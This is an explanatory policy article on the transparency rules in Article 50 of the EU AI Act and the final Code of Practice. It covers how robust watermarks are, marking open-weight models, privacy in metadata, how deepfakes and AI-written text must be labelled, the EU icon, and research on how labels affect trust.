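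The audio results cover a wider range of conditions. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tests nine schemes, rebuilt from open-source code, against 22 types of distortion in 109 configurations, on three public datasets. No scheme survived all 109 configurations, though a watermark that fails a few of them could still be useful. All three groups worked with published schemes, so a company's private watermark may do better or worse.

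The Code's robustness measure seems to reflect such results. Signatories must ensure that their marks withstand ordinary processing, but for deliberate attacks they need only have the marks' resistance assessed. Both duties apply only as far as is technically feasible, but the second is easier to meet. A provider whose watermark fails against a skilled attacker can still comply if it tested for plausible attacks and kept up with the state of the art.

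Marks on text may not meet even the first duty. Bontcheva and colleagues list paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary operations a mark should survive. Anthropic says that text may carry no detectable mark after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, and Southern reports that OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken its watermark. The Code doesn't settle whether these products fail to meet the measure or the feasibility clause excuses them. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how the authorities assess compliance in practice.

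Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the watermarks work, because the final Code requires signatories to give their test documentation only to the authorities. WITNESS had asked for public summaries of each signatory's test results, or at least a right for anyone to request them. It based the request partly on the mistaken premise that signatories enjoy a presumption of conformity, but the request makes sense without that premise.

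Signed metadata can disappear without anyone attacking it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The test used one video and took place before Article 50 applied. It measured what viewers saw rather than how many platforms deleted the metadata, but most viewers would miss the disclosure either way.

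### Open-weight models

The software that runs a model usually adds the watermark. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls that software and can leave out this step. Developers can instead train the model so that the watermark is built into its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This kind of watermark is harder to switch off, although later training can weaken it.

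The March draft dropped the requirement to build marks into the weights, and the final Code did not restore it. Providers of open-source systems must still mark their output if they sign the Code.

WITNESS urged the drafters to restore the original measure. It argued that the rules would cover commercial systems but place no obligation on private individuals using open weights, and that disinformation actors operate in this gap. It proposed that developers add a mark during training, that people who adapt a model preserve it where feasible, and that websites hosting models check for the mark and add one if it is missing. WITNESS accepted that current techniques don't fully withstand aggressive retraining or model merging, but argued that even an imperfect mark would create some friction.

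Unlike the drafters, WITNESS considered the measure within the law's scope. In practice, WITNESS is probably right about casual users, who mostly keep the default settings. Its case is weaker for the organised disinformation actors it emphasises, because they have the strongest motive to remove a mark and can keep using older models that never had one.

### Privacy and signed metadata

WITNESS also worried that marking could reveal who made something. The March draft had privacy safeguards for watermarks and fingerprinting, but none for signed metadata, the layer that can hold the most information. WITNESS did not think the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, solved this problem, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in such metadata. It also expected countries without a similar law to copy the Code.

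Its solution was to require records of the tools used and the edits made, but to leave out anything that pointed to a person unless it was strictly necessary or the user chose to include it. Companies could also delete personal details from an existing record, for example if the person concerned asked.

The final Code partly addresses this by encouraging signatories to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, including it must comply with data protection law, and the Code recommends putting it in a separate field. But the record of tools and edits remained optional, and the drafters did not explicitly permit deleting personal details. A company that removes a name to protect someone would have to rely on the general exception for "legitimate processing" or on data protection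 law.

The risk is small for a typical AI image because the signature identifies the provider, not the user. Anthropic says neither its watermark nor its metadata contains anything that identifies a person. The time stamp might still help someone with access to the provider's records identify the user.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. She hasn't used AI, so Article 50 requires no mark on her footage, and blurring a face would count as standard editing. But some camera makers and editing programs already use C2PA to record where a file came from. If newsrooms and platforms come to distrust files without such a record, she may have to give up her anonymity to be believed.

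## How organisations must label deepfakes and AI-written text

In the Guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that people must be able to see or hear a deployer's notice without using a tool, so the invisible marks that providers put in AI output are not enough. Whether a deployer has to give a notice depends on what it publishes and, for text, on who checked it before publication.

### What counts as a deepfake

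To count as a deepfake, content must closely resemble something existing and falsely appear authentic. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. The picture of the flooded hospital ward is therefore a deepfake even if there is no such hospital, and so is a video of an invented but lifelike customer. This reading is broader than the natural meaning of "existing", and a court could well interpret the word more narrowly. But it suits the purpose of the rule, since a picture of an invented flood can mislead people as badly as a deepfake of a real minister.

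Obviously unrealistic content needs no label. The Commission's examples include people flying unaided, elephants driving cars and an advertisement where mice argue about cheese.

Whether content needs a label depends on who is likely to see it and what they expect, not on the deployer's intentions. A company that uses a realistic avatar of its chief executive to congratulate the staff has to label it, although nobody means to deceive them. If children or older people will foreseeably see a video and take it for real, that may be enough to require a label, even if an average viewer wouldn't be misled. But a company that shows a video only to subscribers doesn't have to assume that it will reach everyone.

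Minor edits, such as correcting colours or removing a passer-by, usually don't turn a photograph into a deepfake. The European Commission is stricter about news pictures than about advertising. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape needs no label if the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car, but a product image that makes the product look better than it is does need one. The Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* also lists an estate agent's photograph of an empty flat that AI has furnished as a deepfake, presumably because the room, unlike the landscape behind the car, is what the customer is buying.

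### Which texts are covered

The labelling duty for text depends on how broadly "published" and "public interest" are interpreted. A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Internal memos and advice to a single client don't count. "Public interest" covers politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate.

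The European Commission's examples of text covered by the rule are a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease, a listed company's reports to investors and a weather service's storm warning on social media. The rule does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. An article that AI wrote before 2 August 2026 still needs a label if it is first published after that date, but a deepfake generated before then does not.

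### The exceptions

**Law enforcement.** Deployers don't have to label deepfakes or AI-written text if a law authorises the use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. That law must specify the purposes and circumstances of the use and protect other people's rights. The exception depends on the use, so it can apply to organisations other than the police. A police force that uses the same software to make a recruitment video still has to label any deepfakes in it.

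Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in art, satire and fiction, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter duty applies only if the work is *evidently* artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar, which the Commission judges by the work's style, where it appears and what the audience expects. If a work is both creative and informative, the normal rules apply.

Bontcheva and colleagues let film-makers put the notice in the opening or end credits or in the accompanying description, and galleries put it on a leaflet or entrance ticket. A notice only in the end credits is hard to reconcile with Article 50(5), which requires it by the time people are first exposed to the content, so a notice at the start is safer.

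AI-written text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Somebody with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spellcheck, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the sign-off.

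The Commission's examples of exempt text include an AI translation that a person has reviewed. This suggests that an unreviewed translation of a news article may need a label, even though translation counts as standard editing under the marking rules.

### What record an organisation should keep

Media companies that follow editorial standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describes the review staff and procedures. They must also publish contact details for the person, post or organisation responsible.

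The Code doesn't require a record of each review, but according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), the exemption is likely to be most useful to organisations that can document a real editorial process, including who reviewed a text and against which policy. That seems right, because if an authority asks about one article, a general policy shows only that someone should have checked it. A log with the reviewer's name, the date and the approved version would take little effort to keep, and would also show whether AI changed the text afterwards.

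Signatories that regularly publish content that needs a label must, where appropriate, have a process for checking that the labels are correct. They must also look into substantiated reports of missing or wrong labels and correct breaches without undue delay.

### The EU icon

Signatories can use the free EU icon or a label of their own that meets the same specifications. The only compulsory visual element is the abbreviation "AI" in capitals of equal height. The abbreviation must be in English unless national language law rules that out. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, offers a set of Slovenian-language icons in *Nabor ikon v slovenskem jeziku za označevanje vsebin, ustvarjenih z UI*.

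The icon has three variants. "AI GENERATED" is for content that AI made entirely, apart from the prompt. "AI MODIFIED" is for human-made content that AI has partly changed, such as a photograph with a swapped face. The basic "AI" icon can stand alone or accompany the deployer's own wording, for example after "voices generated with". The Code encourages but does not require deployers to say whether AI generated or modified the content, and to let people click on the icon for an explanation of what AI changed.

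The December draft proposed a common taxonomy and icon, and the European Commission (2025) asked participants for ideas on audio and interactive versions of the icon. In March, Bontcheva and colleagues split the work into two steps, with a simple, free icon first and the interactive layer later. The taxonomy's distinction between kinds of AI involvement now appears only in the optional words on the icon. A task force is to develop the interactive layer and the audio icon.

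User tests in several member states measured whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icon designs, and how authentic they thought the content was. People noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Bontcheva and colleagues give no sample size or percentages, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was, but they promise that the findings and methodology will be made public.

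The Code accepts a label with only "AI" on it, even though labels with added words tested better. The drafters probably had little choice, because Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that content "has been artificially generated or manipulated" but does not require them to specify which.

### Where the label goes

People must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking on anything. It has to be part of the content or appear on top of it, for example as an overlay in a video player. The March draft had separate rules for live, long and short video. The final Code replaces them with a single rule.

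| Format | March draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Label at every exposure | Label where nothing covers it, for example top right |
| Short video | Label throughout | Label at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions |
| Long video | Label at the start and at regular intervals | Same as short video |
| Live video | Label throughout where feasible, or notices at the start and at regular intervals | Same as short video |
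| Audio | Under 30 seconds: notice at the start. Longer: start, middle and end | Spoken notice at the start; for long or live audio, reminders where appropriate, at least after interruptions |

The final Code encourages but does not require a label that stays on screen throughout a video. The drafters wanted labels to stay visible in screenshots and clips, but a screenshot from the middle of a short video may now show no label.

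For text, the label goes at the top, near the headline or in a colophon (a note about the publication) at the beginning. If AI wrote only part of the text, deployers may label just that part. For a deepfake that stays inside a company, such as a training video, a notice in the software or the room is enough.

### Accessibility

The label must also be accessible to people with impaired sight or hearing. The Code lists high-contrast icons, compatibility with screen readers, audio descriptions and, for audio, cues such as a vibration before playback. A spoken notice must use plain language and be in English or the language of the content. If the device has a screen, a visible label must accompany the spoken notice. For a visual deepfake, a spoken notice can only supplement the visible label.

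These measures follow existing EU accessibility law, and the European Commission confirms that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements. A deployer therefore has to check whether accessibility law covers its product or service. The March draft set a minimum contrast ratio, printed as "4:5:1" and presumably meant to be 4.5:1, the usual web standard for text, but the final Code doesn't specify a ratio. The EU icon comes in half-transparent versions as well as solid black and white, and a half-transparent white icon could easily be unreadable over a bright sky. The deployer is responsible for choosing a version that is readable against its background.

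### Three cases

Suppose a lobbying firm posts a realistic 40-second video in which a minister announces her resignation. It is a deepfake, and no exception applies. If AI made the whole video, the firm can show the "AI GENERATED" icon from the first frame, away from captions and logos. If AI altered a real speech, "AI MODIFIED" fits better. A plain "AI" would be enough in either case. The label doesn't make the video lawful under other rules, but it can affect how they apply. DLA Piper notes that French criminal law punishes distributing AI-generated images or words of an identifiable person without consent, unless their artificial origin is obvious or disclosed.

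If a broadcaster shows the same video in a weekly satirical programme, the lighter rule applies, and the broadcaster can put the notice in the opening titles or beside the video on its website. If it then posts the 40-second video alone on social media, it should use the normal label, because viewers may not realise that the video is satire without the rest of the programme.

In the third case, a newspaper uses AI to draft an article on a town council's budget. An editor checks the figures against the council's documents, rewrites a paragraph and approves the text, and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility, so the article needs no label. It would need one if the editor had only corrected the spelling, or if software had rewritten the article after approval. A realistic AI-generated photograph of the council meeting would need a label however carefully the editor checked it, because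 the exemption covers only text. The unlabelled article may still contain the AI provider's watermark, which someone with the right detector could find.

### What labels do to belief and trust

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) randomly assigned 911 participants to one of ten label designs or to a control group, and showed them social media posts. The designs differed in tone, colour and icons, position, and level of detail. Labels made people significantly more likely to believe that the content came from AI, but trust in the label depended on its design. The full results of the EU's own tests would therefore be useful.

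*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), a German study, examined whether labels protect people from false information. Researchers held five focus groups, then ran an online survey with real and AI-generated images. The survey had 1,342 participants, according to the Horst Görtz Institute's *AI Labels in Practice*. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, reports that labels reduced belief in false AI-generated images, but also made people more likely to trust unlabelled false images and to doubt labelled true ones.

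Both side effects matter for the Code. Plenty of false content will have no label, because Article 50 doesn't bind private individuals, and people who spread disinformation will ignore it. Readers who get used to labels may trust this unlabelled content more. A label on the storm warning might have the opposite effect and lead people to doubt accurate advice. The weather service can avoid this by having a qualified person check the warning and by taking responsibility for it, though the check takes time in an emergency.

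A survey also can't reproduce everything that affects people online. *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory*, a commentary from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, reports that supportive comments and signs that a post is going viral can compete with a label or even override it.

### Objections to the labels

Some researchers wanted labels to tell people more. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) summarises the advice that the labelling group received from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, and the AI, Media & Democracy Lab. AlgoSoc warned that readers who see "AI-generated" on a headline become sceptical because they assume that no human was involved. It recommended explaining what AI did and how people checked the result. The Code's second layer could cover the first point, but it is optional. The exemption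 for reviewed text probably helps more, since a newsroom that checks its articles won't have to label them.

AlgoSoc also feared that people would take a missing label as a sign of human authorship, and suggested a quality label describing the safeguards behind the content. The drafters did not adopt this idea, and state that the label shows the origin of content, not its trustworthiness. A quality label would be hard to base on a law that only requires disclosure, but the German survey suggests that the concern about missing labels is justified.

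Google and others worried about too many labels. The Code lets deployers build the label into notices they already use, and sector associations can agree on common practices. But the Code can't narrow the law's scope, and the Commission broadly interprets the word "existing" in the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, so more harmless commercial images will need labels.

The Code makes more allowance for creative and editorial freedom. Artists can keep the label outside the frame, and the review policy must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

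### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

Article 50 does not require platforms that only host content to label it or preserve its marks, but the Code encourages signatories that run platforms to offer the EU icon or an equivalent in their upload tools. It also encourages deployers to work with platforms so that labels stay on content as it spreads. The European Commission accepts that a deployer can meet its labelling duty on a platform by using that platform's tool, provided the label is clear enough. The deployer remains responsible, and needs another label if it publishes the content elsewhere. A platform that uses AI to make its own marketing videos is also a deployer.

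Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, separately requires the largest platforms and search engines to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the systemic risks they identify, such as harm to elections. Possible measures include prominently marking realistic fakes and giving users an easy way to indicate such content (Article 35(1)(k)).

This provision is broader than Article 50 because it covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software, and can lead a platform to label deepfakes that private individuals post. Providers' machine-readable marks can help the platform find them. But labelling is only one of the listed measures, so a platform could argue that others are enough.

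Neither kind of label affects whether content is legal. If someone reports a labelled deepfake as illegal, the platform has to assess it as though the label weren't there.
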